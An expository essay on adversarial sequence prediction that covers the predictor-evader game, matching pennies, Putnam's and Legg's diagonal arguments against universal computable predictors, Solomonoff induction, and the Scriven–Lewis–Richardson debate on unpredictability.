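# Adversarial sequence prediction and the worst case for learning agents

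## The prediction game and the terms it needs

Adversarial sequence prediction is a two-player game in which a predictor guesses the next symbol of a sequence and an evader chooses that symbol. The evader wins whenever the guess is wrong. Computability theory, learning theory and game theory each have a version of the game because it models a target that can react to being predicted, which ordinary forecasting leaves out. For example, a bidder who notices that a rival has worked out her habits will change her bid. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) includes financial markets, warfare and politics among the settings where variants of the game occur. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the idea to earlier work by Scriven, who set a predictor against an avoider to argue that unpredictability is innate to humans, and by Lewis and Richardson, who used the same set-up to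 refute him.

### The rules, and a few rounds by hand

The symbols are bits, 0 or 1. A predictor p is a rule that takes a finite string of bits and returns one bit, and so is an evader e. After n rounds the evader has emitted x₁x₂…xₙ and the predictor has guessed y₁y₂…yₙ. In the next round

yₙ₊₁ = p(x₁x₂…xₙ) and xₙ₊₁ = e(y₁y₂…yₙ).

The predictor wins the round if the two bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) specifies that both players choose at the same time, that each sees the other's bit only afterwards, and that both rules take the empty string as input in the first round.

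A predictor could guess 0 in the first round and, in each later round, guess the evader's previous bit. An evader could emit 1 in the first round and, in each later round, emit the opposite of the predictor's previous guess.

| Round | Evader's bit x | Predictor's guess y | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Evader |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Predictor |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Evader |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Predictor |

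In round 5 the evader emits 1 and the predictor guesses 0, exactly as in round 1. Each rule depends only on the other side's last bit, so the same four rounds repeat forever and the players split the wins.

A different predictor does much better against this evader. It guesses 1, 0, 1, 0, … regardless of what the evader emits. Because the evader always contradicts the previous guess, it also emits 1, 0, 1, 0, … and loses every round. But a second evader that emits 0, 1, 0, 1, … beats this predictor every time. Some other predictor beats that evader, and so on, so how good a rule is depends on the rule it plays against.

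Under Hibbard's strict criterion for victory, the predictor *learns to predict* the evader if it is right in every round after some round r, and the evader *learns to evade* the predictor if the predictor is wrong in every round after some round. Neither happens in the four-round cycle above. The criterion sets no deadline, and Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that there may be no way to tell when the last error has occurred.

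Brand and Dowe use a softer score, the share of rounds that a player wins in the long run. That share may never settle. If one side wins ten rounds, the other wins the next hundred, the first wins the next thousand, and so on, the running share keeps swinging back and forth. They therefore take the midpoint between the lowest and highest levels that the running share keeps returning to. If the share settles, the score is the value it settles at.

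An evader may also ignore the guesses and emit bits that depend only on the round number. Predicting such an evader is ordinary sequence prediction, which is therefore a special case of the game. A predictor that could learn every evader would also learn every sequence that a program can produce. Any proof that no predictor can learn all such sequences would therefore also show that no predictor can learn every evader.

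Hibbard observes that flipping every bit a predictor's program outputs turns it into an evader's program, and that flipping every bit an evader's program reads turns it into a predictor's. When the two converted programs play each other, the new evader wins every round that the old predictor won. Flipping a bit takes almost no computation, so neither role has a built-in advantage under these rules.

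### Programs, and how long they are

Most theorems about the game restrict the players to rules that a computer could carry out. The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a finite table of instructions, a current state, and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. A machine with just two states can produce an infinite sequence. In state A it writes 0, moves right and switches to B; in state B it writes 1, moves right and switches to A. The tape fills with 010101…. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any other machine as input and simulates it, so we can discuss programs without specifying the hardware they run on.

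A function is computable if some program returns its value and halts on every input. "Return the last bit, or 0 if the string is empty" is computable. "Go through the string from the start, and begin again at the end, until you find a 1" can't be used as a predictor, because it runs forever on the input 000 and never makes a prediction. A sequence is computable if some program writes it out bit by bit. The binary digits of π are an example, and *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) uses them to show how much depends on the class of predictors. It notes that an algorithm can generate the digits and so predict them perfectly, while a finite-state machine, whose memory has a fixed size, must make mistakes. If we list all programs in order and let the nth bit be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise, no program can write out the resulting sequence. Most infinite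 sequences are not computable, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many programs.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify an object. For a sequence ω and a universal machine U, Legg defines

K(ω) = the length in bits of the shortest program q such that U(q) = ω,

and sets K(ω) to infinity if no such program exists. The same definition works for finite strings. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program with a counter prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly do not. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and 2ⁿ strings of length n, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

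A sequence's complexity depends on the choice of U, but only up to an additive constant. Suppose U and V are two universal machines, and an interpreter for V's programs takes 5,000 bits when written for U. Any program for V then runs on U when prefixed with the interpreter, so for every sequence, complexity measured on U exceeds complexity measured on V by at most 5,000 bits. The constant depends on the two machines and does not grow with the sequence. A claim like "this short string has complexity 12" is therefore uninformative by itself, and theorems in this area typically hold "up to a constant".

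A sequence can be highly complex and still easy to learn. Legg's example is a long incompressible string x followed by zeros forever (x0000…). A longer x makes the complexity as high as we like, but a predictor that always guesses 0 still learns the sequence, because all its errors fall within x, which is finite.

### What the opponent may know

A predictor's worst-case performance depends on what the evader knows when it chooses its next bit. The evader may know the predictor's rule, the probabilities the rule assigns to the next guess, or the guess itself.

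If the predictor's rule p is deterministic, an evader that knows p can work out each guess in advance. The predictor's input is the evader's past output, so the evader can run p on that output and emit the opposite of the guess. Doing this in every round produces the diagonal sequence of p, on which p is never right.

Now suppose the predictor uses chance. After seeing x₁…xₙ, it guesses 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. An evader that knows the rule and has time to run it can work out q. It then emits the less likely bit, so the predictor is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. Legg uses this construction to argue that randomising does not solve the predictor's problem, since it still does no better than random guessing. That is true, but being right half the time is much better than never being right, and the predictor gains this only because the evader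 cannot see the outcome of the random choice. If the evader sees that outcome before it moves, it wins every round again.

Papers differ in what the opponent sees before choosing the outcome. In *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, the opponent, named Reality, sees each prediction before announcing the outcome. If the predictor had to announce a bit, Reality could always choose the opposite one. But the protocol allows predictions from a more general space and scores them with a loss function, so a predictor might announce 0.5 and incur a moderate loss whatever Reality does.

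An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, though it may know the predictor's rule. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each symbol after seeing the predictor's earlier guesses. Against a deterministic predictor, the two are equally powerful, because an oblivious adversary that knows the rule can simulate the entire game beforehand. Against a randomised predictor, an adaptive adversary can do much better. For example, a predictor might flip a single coin at the start and repeat the resulting guess forever. It will be right in half the rounds on average against any sequence fixed in advance, but an adaptive adversary sees the first guess and wins every round from the second on. If the predictor instead flips a fresh coin each round, its earlier guesses can't be used to predict the next one, so the adaptive adversary has no advantage.

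Learning theorists still state results for both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies adversaries that must draw their examples from distributions within a restricted class, which allows for settings between purely random data and a fully hostile opponent. It characterises the classes in which learning is possible against each kind of adversary.

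### Matching pennies

A single round of the prediction game is the textbook game of matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) calls the two games "mathematically identical". With a stake of 1 per round, the payoffs are as follows, with the predictor's listed first.

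| | Evader plays 0 | Evader plays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor plays 0 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Predictor plays 1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

If the predictor plays 1 with probability q, it wins with probability 1 − q against an evader that plays 0, and with probability q against an evader that plays 1. Its guaranteed chance of winning is the smaller of the two. This is 0 when the predictor makes a definite choice (q = 0 or q = 1) and largest when q = 1/2, where the chance is one half whatever the evader plays. Over many rounds, a predictor that flips a fresh fair coin each time wins half of them on average against any evader that cannot see the flips, however clever or fast. A fixed rule guarantees no wins, because for every such rule some evader wins every round.

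The same calculation holds for the evader, so both players flipping fair coins is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. It is the only equilibrium of the single round. The repeated game has others, but Brand and Dowe note that all of them give each side half.

The safe coin is fair because the stakes are even. In his *Math 340* lecture notes on matrix games, Friedman (2014) works through a matching game with uneven stakes. Alice wins 1 or 4 dollars from Betty when their choices match, depending on the choice, and loses 2 or 3 when they differ. If Alice must announce her choice, the best she can do is lose 2. If she announces that she will flip a fair coin, Betty can pick the reply that costs Alice 1 on average. If she announces a coin that lands 70 to 30, she loses 0.2 on average whatever Betty does, and no other coin does better.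 Likewise, the safe coin is biased for a forecaster who loses more from a missed alarm than from a false one.

The coin also has to be flipped again in every round. Brand and Dowe prove that there is no equilibrium if each player instead draws one halting program at the start, from any probability distribution it likes, and lets that program play the whole game. For any ε > 0, some finite list of programs has total probability at least 1 − ε under the evader's distribution. A predictor can store that list in its own program. It imitates the first program on the list until it makes an error, then imitates the second, and so on. If the evader's program is on the list, the predictor makes only finitely many errors and wins every round after the last one. The evader can use the same method against any distribution the predictor chooses. Each side can therefore win against a known distribution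 with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so no pair of distributions is an equilibrium.

### Three standards of success

The fair coin is safe, and it learns nothing. Against an evader that always emits 0, it is still wrong half the time after a million rounds. Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard:

- A predictor is eventually always right if it makes only finitely many errors or, where it announces probabilities, as in Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, if the probability that it gives to the actual next bit tends to 1.
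- It has low regret if its total loss exceeds that of the best rule in some chosen reference class by an amount that becomes negligible per round.
- It is not exploitable if no opponent, or none working within a stated budget, can reliably hold it below the score that the game allows it to secure.

Against an evader that always emits 0, a predictor that guesses by flipping a fair coin never reaches a point after which it is always right. After 1,000 rounds, its regret relative to the rule "always guess 0" is about 500 errors. But no evader can push the coin's expected share of wins below half, whereas the rule "always guess 0" loses every round to an evader that always emits 1. Disagreements about how a learner should face an adversary are mainly about whether it should eventually stop making errors, keep its regret low, or guarantee a share of wins against every opponent.

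## Why no computable predictor learns every computable sequence

If learning a sequence means predicting correctly in every round after some point, then every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. A construction of only a few lines gives a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong in every round.

### The diagonal construction

The sequence in question is the diagonal sequence, in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For a computable predictor p, and with λ for the empty string, its bits are

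x₁ = 1 − p(λ), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

The sequence is computable because p halts on every string, so a program containing a copy of p can always compute the next bit.

Suppose p guesses the bit that has occurred more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

| Round | Bits so far | 1s and 0s so far | Guess | Next bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
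| 2 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

After an even number of bits, the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, so p guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. After an odd number of bits, there is one more 1 than 0, so p guesses 1 and the next bit is 0. The diagonal sequence is therefore 1010…. A two-line program that writes 1, then 0, and loops back to the start generates this sequence and also predicts it perfectly.

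A special case can stop the predictor from ever erring on 1010…. As long as the bits so far match that pattern, the predictor continues it, and otherwise it guesses the majority. But its first guess is now 1, so its diagonal sequence starts with 0. The special case never applies after that, and the full sequence is 01101010…, which is just as easy to generate as 1010….

A more ambitious repair is to go through all programs in order and follow the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far. But some programs stop writing without ever halting, and a predictor waiting for such a program's next bit never makes a guess. A list of programs that all keep writing and together produce every computable sequence would solve this. No program can generate such a list. If one could, this predictor would be computable and would learn every computable sequence, but it would fail on its own diagonal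 sequence, which would also be computable.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Hilary Putnam used the argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap defined the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as the conditional probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The probabilities come from a measure function P, which assigns them to descriptions of the world.

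Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets the argument out for a language with one property, G, and an endless row of individuals. A computable hypothesis settles, for each individual in turn, whether it has G. If we write 1 for "has G" and 0 for "lacks G", the hypothesis is a computable bit sequence. Putnam asked two things of P:

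- If a computable hypothesis is true, then after enough confirming individuals the probability that P gives to the next instance rises above 0.5 and stays there.
- For any true computable hypothesis, and from any point in the sequence, we can compute a number of further confirming individuals that is enough to bring that probability above 0.5.

Putnam required convergence because he thought our actual inductive methods would eventually detect any computable pattern, so a reconstruction of those methods should do the same. He required P to be computable because otherwise no one could follow it.

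No P can meet both conditions. To show this, we start with individuals that all have G and compute how many it takes before P gives the next one more than an even chance of having G. We make that next individual lack G, then continue with individuals that have G until P again gives the next one more than an even chance, and repeat. The pattern is computable because we can compute every switching point. But at infinitely many places P gives less than 0.5 to what happens, so its confirmation of the true hypothesis never stays above 0.5. Later versions of the argument require P itself to be computable, which allows a simpler construction in which every individual goes against P's prediction. In a radio address, Putnam stated the conclusion more broadly, as an argument against the possible existence of a "cleverest possible" learning machine.

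Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that individuals come in any order. Where order did matter, he would consider only "laws of finite span", under which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a pattern a good method should find was that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, but Putnam thought existing methods were quite capable of establishing it.

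Carnap's restriction avoids the theorem. A deterministic law of finite span produces a sequence that eventually repeats, and some computable predictors learn every such sequence. The diagonal sequence of such a predictor never starts repeating, so the restriction excludes it. The majority predictor still fails under the restriction, because 1010… follows a law of span one.

Putnam also claimed that only measure functions had this defect. He proposed the hypothetico-deductive method instead, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually adopts it for good. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour objected in 1994 that this guarantee depends on where the proposals come from, and Sterkenburg agrees. A stream that includes every computable hypothesis, and only hypotheses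 that always give a prediction, cannot itself be computable. If the stream is part of the method, the method is not computable either. If it comes from outside, perhaps from scientists' creative intuition, a Carnapian can use the same source. A Bayesian who gives positive prior probability to every hypothesis in a countable class will also converge on the true one if the class contains it. Putnam's theorem therefore applies to any method whose next prediction depends only on the observations so far, whether or not the method is probabilistic.

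### How complex the bad sequence is

If the diagonal sequence were vastly more complicated than the predictor, failing to learn it might not matter much. Legg rules this out in his Lemma 3.3. Take the shortest program that computes p's guesses. To generate the diagonal sequence, we only need to add a wrapper that feeds this program the bits so far, flips its answer and writes the result down. The wrapper is the same for every predictor. If c is its length, the diagonal sequence ω satisfies

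K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

For example, if the wrapper takes 200 bits, a predictor of complexity 10,000 is always wrong on some sequence of complexity at most 10,200.

Conversely, Legg proves that every computable sequence has a predictor hardly more complex than the sequence itself. This predictor counts the bits so far, runs the sequence's own program one bit further and returns that bit. The difficulty therefore arises only when one program has to learn every computable sequence.

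A predictor that outputs probabilities fails less badly, but a sequence that always takes the less likely bit still holds it to chance. To generate such a sequence, Legg's program estimates p's probabilities by simulation. The estimate can't be exact in general, but it can be as accurate as we like. Suppose the program estimates the probability to within 2⁻ⁿ in round n, and emits 1 if the estimate is at most one half and 0 otherwise. Then p is right in round n with probability at most 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ. The excesses add up to at most 1, so even in an infinitely long game the expected number of correct guesses never exceeds half the rounds by more than one. (Legg notes that Dawid had earlier pointed out that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences.)

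Sterkenburg gives the version for logarithmic loss, in which a predictor that assigned probability q to the actual bit loses −log₂ q. On the sequence just described, p never assigns the actual bit a probability much above one half, so it loses at least about one bit per round. A predictor that contains the sequence's program loses nothing, so p's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

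### How much a predictor must contain

Since no computable predictor learns all computable sequences, we might settle for one that learns all the simple ones. Legg writes Cₙ for the set of sequences with complexity at most n, and Pₙ for the set of predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ. He shows that the simplest predictor in Pₙ has complexity roughly n.

Legg's Lemma 4.2 shows that about n bits are enough by describing a predictor. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of length n or less that write bits forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have written at least k + 1 bits. It then looks for an output whose first k bits match what it has seen, and guesses that output's next bit. If several outputs match, it uses the one whose program comes first in a fixed order, and if none matches, it guesses a fixed bit.

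Suppose, for example, that there are only five programs. Three of them write forever, producing 000000…, 010101… and 011011…. A fourth writes 0110 and halts, and a fifth runs without writing anything. Here h = 3. While the predictor has seen three bits or fewer, the halting program may be among the first three to write enough, and the predictor may follow it. Once the predictor has seen four bits, only the three endless programs can write a fifth, so the wait always ends with those three. Their outputs all differ within the first three bits, so only the true one still matches and the predictor makes no further errors. Without h, the predictor could not tell when it was safe to stop waiting for the silent program.

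There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of length n or less, so Legg can encode h in n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 this is about 1,021 bits. The rest of the code adds a constant number of bits, so some predictor in Pₙ has complexity at most n + O(log n), where O(log n) is a term that grows no faster than a multiple of log n.

Legg's Theorem 4.3 shows that no predictor in Pₙ can have complexity much below n. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. By Lemma 3.3, the diagonal sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, so K(p) > n − c. This bound holds even when the predictor has unlimited time and data. He adds that similar results hold for complexity measures that account for time or memory, provided that flipping a bit takes little of either.

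So no program can compute h from n. If one could, the predictor in Lemma 4.2 could store n instead of h, which would take only about log₂ n bits. For large n, the predictor's complexity would be far below n − c, contradicting Theorem 4.3. Lemma 4.2 therefore proves that a suitable predictor exists for every n but doesn't give a way to construct one.

Under Theorem 4.3, each short predictor could fail on a different sequence. Legg's Theorem 6.1 is stronger. For each n, there is a single computable sequence, of complexity at most n + O(log n), on which every predictor shorter than n fails.

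The proof combines all the predictors shorter than n into one meta-predictor, which stores their number, N. After seeing k bits, the meta-predictor runs every program shorter than n on all strings of up to k bits, until N programs have halted on all of them. It then copies the guess of the program with the fewest errors so far among these N. For small k, some of the N programs may not be predictors, because they would run forever on longer strings, but from some k on they are exactly the N predictors.

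On the meta-predictor's diagonal sequence, the candidate with the best record makes an error in every round. Suppose one candidate made only 10 errors in total. Then the best record in every round would be 10 errors or fewer, and the candidate holding it would make another. Each candidate can do this at most 11 times before its count exceeds 10, so this can't continue for more than 11N rounds, but the sequence is infinite. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 10, so every predictor shorter than n makes infinitely many errors on this sequence.

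The same calculation shows that, once the list of candidates has settled, the theorem guarantees only about one error per candidate in every N rounds, and the only general bound on N is 2ⁿ. For n = 100, that may mean one error in 10³⁰ rounds. A predictor that errs this rarely still hasn't learned the sequence in Legg's sense, but its errors would hardly matter in practice. The sequences in Theorem 6.1 are also extremely slow to compute, since Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose kth bit some program outputs in fewer than 2ᵏ steps.

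### Legg's incompleteness result

Even if someone wrote down a predictor in Pₙ, perhaps by guessing the right value of h, Legg's Theorem 7.1 implies that for large n nobody could prove that it was in Pₙ. More precisely, for any consistent formal system that can express claims of the form "p is in Pₙ", there is a number m such that for every n above m, the system proves no true claim of this form, although infinitely many are true.

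The proof follows Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a fixed n, consider a program that searches all proofs in the formal system until it finds a proof that some predictor p is in Pₙ, then outputs p and halts. The program contains a description of the formal system, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes O(log n) bits. If the search succeeds, the program is a short description of p, so K(p) is at most a constant plus O(log n). But a predictor in Pₙ has complexity greater than n − c. These bounds contradict each other when n is above some threshold m, so for such n the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

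A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, so the limit seems low, but the claim that can't be proved is very strong: that a predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits, including those that take an extremely long time to compute. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs that a predictor learns all repeating sequences, or all sequences computable within some time limit, and Legg gives proofs of the latter kind. It also allows conditional proofs, such as Lemma 4.2, which proves that the predictor is in Pₙ if h has the right value. People can still build and use a predictor without being able to prove that it belongs to Pₙ.

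Legg concludes that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends this to reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses actions to earn rewards, because the agent has to predict those rewards. His conclusion seems to me stronger than the theorem supports, if "very general" is meant in any ordinary sense. Experiments can't establish that a predictor belongs to Pₙ either, since no finite run shows that it has made its last error. The theorem rules out one particular kind of guarantee, which a designer who cares about a narrower class of sequences may never need.

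### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that learns every computable sequence. It gives each possible source of the data a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted average of the sources that still fit the data seen so far.

The three endless sequences from the toy example show how this works. The predictor starts by giving 000000… a weight of 1/2, and 010101… and 011011… a weight of 1/4 each. Suppose the actual sequence is 011011…. In the first round, all three sources have a 0, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 1. In the second round, sources with half the total weight have a 1, so it gives 1 a probability of 1/2. The actual bit is 1, which eliminates 000000…. The two remaining sources have equal weight and disagree about the third bit, so the actual bit again gets 1/2. After that, only the true source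 remains, and the predictor gives every bit a probability of 1. The product of all these probabilities is 1/4, the true sequence's starting weight.

In general, if the true sequence has weight w, the probabilities q₁, q₂, … that the predictor gives to the actual bits have a product of at least w, however long the game lasts. The true source always contributes w to the probability of the bits seen so far, and the other sources can only add to it. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln qₜ over all rounds is at most ln(1/w). Since (1 − q)² ≤ 1 − q ≤ −ln q, it follows that

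(1 − q₁)² + (1 − q₂)² + (1 − q₃)² + … ≤ ln(1/w).

The total squared error is finite, so the error in each round tends to zero. Solomonoff's weights come from feeding random bits to a universal machine, which gives a sequence with a K-bit program a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error is at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. The product of the probabilities given to the actual bits also never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each round in which the actual bit gets a probability of one half or less at least halves that product, so there are at most 1,000 such rounds. If the predictor always names the more likely bit, it therefore makes at most 1,000 errors.

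Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for data from a computable random process. Sterkenburg presents it in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The sum of this distance between the predicted and true distributions over all rounds has a finite expected value.

The diagonal construction shows that such a predictor can't be computable. If it were, we could compute a sequence that always contradicted its predictions, yet it would have to converge on that sequence too. The incomputability comes from programs that stop producing output. A mixture has to include them because no program can list only the ones that keep producing output. We can estimate the probability of a given string by running more programs for longer, and each new result can only raise the estimate. The estimates approach the true value from below, but we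 never know how far below it they are.

Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, proves a result that explains why these probabilities have an odd form. Suppose we can compute lower bounds that converge to each probability, and the probabilities of x0 and x1 always add up to the probability of x. If we can compute the probability of x, then subtracting the lower bounds for x1 from it gives upper bounds that converge to the probability of x0. Together with the lower bounds for x0, these let us compute its probability to any accuracy. By repeating this from the empty string onwards, we can compute the whole distribution. A universal predictor isn't computable, so its probabilities can't always add up. Some probability is lost at each step, and one interpretation is that it belongs to the possibility that the sequence stops. Schubert also shows that such a predictor gives the prefixes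 of an infinite sequence probabilities that stay above some positive number exactly when the sequence is computable.

### Whether Solomonoff induction escapes the diagonal argument

Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, using a class of probability assignments that an algorithm can approximate from below and whose total probability may be less than one. Unlike the class of computable probability distributions, this one contains universal members, which give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it, where the fraction depends only on the other member. Enlarging the class also yields a universal member in the theory of computable functions. If a computable function f(i, x) is defined everywhere, it cannot reproduce every computable function of x that is defined everywhere, because f(x, x) + 1 is such a function and differs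 from f(i, x) at x = i. If we also allow functions that are undefined for some inputs, a universal one exists. The argument above then fails because f(x, x) may be undefined, in which case f(x, x) + 1 is undefined too.

Levin's class suggests a way around Putnam's argument. If we regard its members as all the possible learning machines, then a universal member is itself a possible learning machine, and its total logarithmic loss on any sequence exceeds that of any rival by at most a constant. Sterkenburg compares this to Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that induction would succeed if any method could. In his 2018 article, Sterkenburg takes the constant bound to mean that the universal machine converges on the truth whenever some learning machine does. In his 2026 chapter, he treats that as too strong and keeps only the bound on total loss. A predictor can satisfy this bound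 without converging, because it can repeatedly build up a small lead over a rival across many rounds and then lose it on one bad prediction.

Sterkenburg's main objection is that a learning machine's predictions are conditional probabilities. To predict a 1 after x, we divide the probability of x1 by the probability of x. Suppose the current lower bounds are 0.06 for x1 and 0.10 for x, which gives a prediction of 0.6. If further computation raises the bound for x to 0.20 and leaves the bound for x1 unchanged, the prediction drops to 0.3. So although we can approach both probabilities from below, our estimates of their ratio may go up and down.

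Sterkenburg proves that no way of calculating the ratio avoids this problem, which Leike and Hutter had proved differently in 2015. If we could approximate the predictions from below, we could use Putnam's original construction. We would start with a run of 0s and keep computing until some lower bound shows that the predictor gives another 0 a probability above 0.5. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns the sequence 000…. We would then put a 1 there, start a new run of 0s, and repeat. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor never converges, although it is supposed to converge on every computable sequence.

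The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but with no indication of how close they are. If we count all limit-computable predictors as possible learning machines, the diagonal construction applies to that larger class, using a limit-computable sequence, and no member is universal. Sterkenburg shows that at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability, too, a predictor that is good enough for the whole class falls outside it.

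A defender of Solomonoff's predictor can drop the claim that it is the best possible learning machine and keep the true claim that it learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg replies that if computability no longer matters, a plain mixture over all computable distributions also learns every computable sequence. Its probabilities sum to one, and the assumption behind it is easier to state.

Solomonoff replied that his predictor can serve as a "gold standard" for computable methods to approximate. We could, for example, limit the number of steps that each program may run and raise the limit as hardware improves. Sterkenburg answers that any computable approximation loses the one property that made the original special, its ability to learn every computable sequence. He adds that the advice rules out no computable predictor, because for any such predictor we can choose a universal machine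 and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation.

His answer is convincing against the claim that the ideal determines which approximation we should choose, but it doesn't make mixtures useless. A computable mixture over a computable list of sources still has the bound of ln(1/w) for every source on its list. It has no guarantee for sequences outside the list, which always include its own diagonal sequence.

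### Whether failing somewhere makes a poor learner

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence whose every term it predicts wrongly, so we can't judge a predictor by whether such a sequence exists. Yet the majority predictor's inability to learn 1010… does seem to be a fault.

Every computable predictor can be improved, so none is best, and a predictor can't be faulted simply because a better one exists. We can improve any predictor p by adding a special case. While the bits so far match p's diagonal sequence, the new predictor continues that sequence, and otherwise it guesses as p does. Any other sequence departs from the diagonal one after finitely many bits, and from then on the new predictor agrees with p. It therefore learns everything that p learns, plus the diagonal sequence, for a fixed number of extra bits of code.

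It is more useful to compare predictors by which sequences they miss. The majority predictor misses every repeating pattern in which both bits keep occurring, and such patterns are common in real data, such as the cycle of day and night or a machine that switches on and off. A predictor that searches for repeating patterns misses other sequences, but most users would prefer it. Sterkenburg draws a similar lesson in the 2026 chapter. Every computable learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it suits some kinds of data and not others, and he thinks it more helpful to ask what the bias is than to aim for universality. Carnap appealed to this kind of judgement in his remark about what physicists take seriously.

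Legg's criterion also does not account for how many errors a predictor makes or how long it takes to guess. A predictor that errs once every 10³⁰ rounds counts as a failure. The predictor in Lemma 4.2 learns every sequence of complexity up to n, but for n = 1,000 it would have to run up to 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs before each guess. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns, although he expects the analysis to be much harder.

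An evader that has p's code can compute p's diagonal sequence, which an unrelated process would produce only by coincidence. A deterministic predictor's ability to learn many other sequences doesn't help it against such an evader.

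## The view that the side with more computation wins

An evader that can run the predictor's program in time to use the result wins every round, and so does a predictor that can run the evader's program. When each side tries to run the other's program, we might expect the side with more computing power to win. This idea came from a dispute among philosophers about whether human choices are predictable.

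### A person who defies every prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person, whom he calls a "contrapredictive", who cares more about surprising a predictor than about what she chooses. For example, two options may be worth 5 and 3 to her, and surprising the predictor may add a bonus of 4. If the predictor expects her to take the first option, she prefers the second, which is now worth 7. She will defy any prediction as long as the bonus exceeds the largest difference in value between her options.

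The predictor keeps his prediction secret, but she knows what information he has and can work out what it implies about her choice. If it implied that she would take the first option, she would take the second, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concludes that true information about her implies no prediction of her choice. He compares this with Gödel's theorem, because giving the predictor more information doesn't help once she has it too. A programmer could easily give a computer the same motive, so the argument also applies to machines. In his view, determinism therefore doesn't imply that every choice is predictable in principle.

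She could also choose at random. With n options, a random choice matches the prediction with probability 1/n. If a surprise is worth u, working out the prediction and choosing something else therefore gains her u/n more on average than choosing at random, or u/2 when there are two options.

The predictor gains nothing by reversing his first prediction to allow for her defiance, because she works out his final prediction, however many reversals led to it. But Scriven notes that a person with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once, so with two options she can't defy two predictors who disagree.

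Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, object that the argument needs both people to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, his failure shows only that he needed more, and if the person avoiding prediction runs out, she never learns which prediction to defy. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor can finish only if he has at least 1,000 more steps than she does, and she can finish only if she has at least 1,000 more than he does. Then no pair of budgets lets both finish. If each side instead needed 1,000 steps plus half of what the other side has, both could finish with 2,000 steps each. Scriven assumes that some pair of budgets lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

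Lewis and Richardson suspect that an ambiguity makes the premise look harmless. For any avoider, some predictor can do enough calculation to predict him, and for any predictor, some avoider can do enough to escape prediction. Neither claim implies that a predictor and an avoider can both do enough against each other. They accept that every predictor faces some avoider he can't predict, which the diagonal construction also shows for programs, but Scriven wanted a single avoider whom no predictor can predict.

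He could get one by letting her calculate for as long as she needs before choosing, but then the predictor may do the same. If either finishes, the other eventually finishes too, and the Compatibility Premise is true after all. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

Part of their case against the premise is that it leads to Scriven's conclusion, which would hardly persuade anyone who accepts that conclusion. A better argument, for programs, is that if each starts by running the other in full, neither ever returns a bit. If both did finish with correct results, the avoider's bit would have to both equal the prediction and differ from it.

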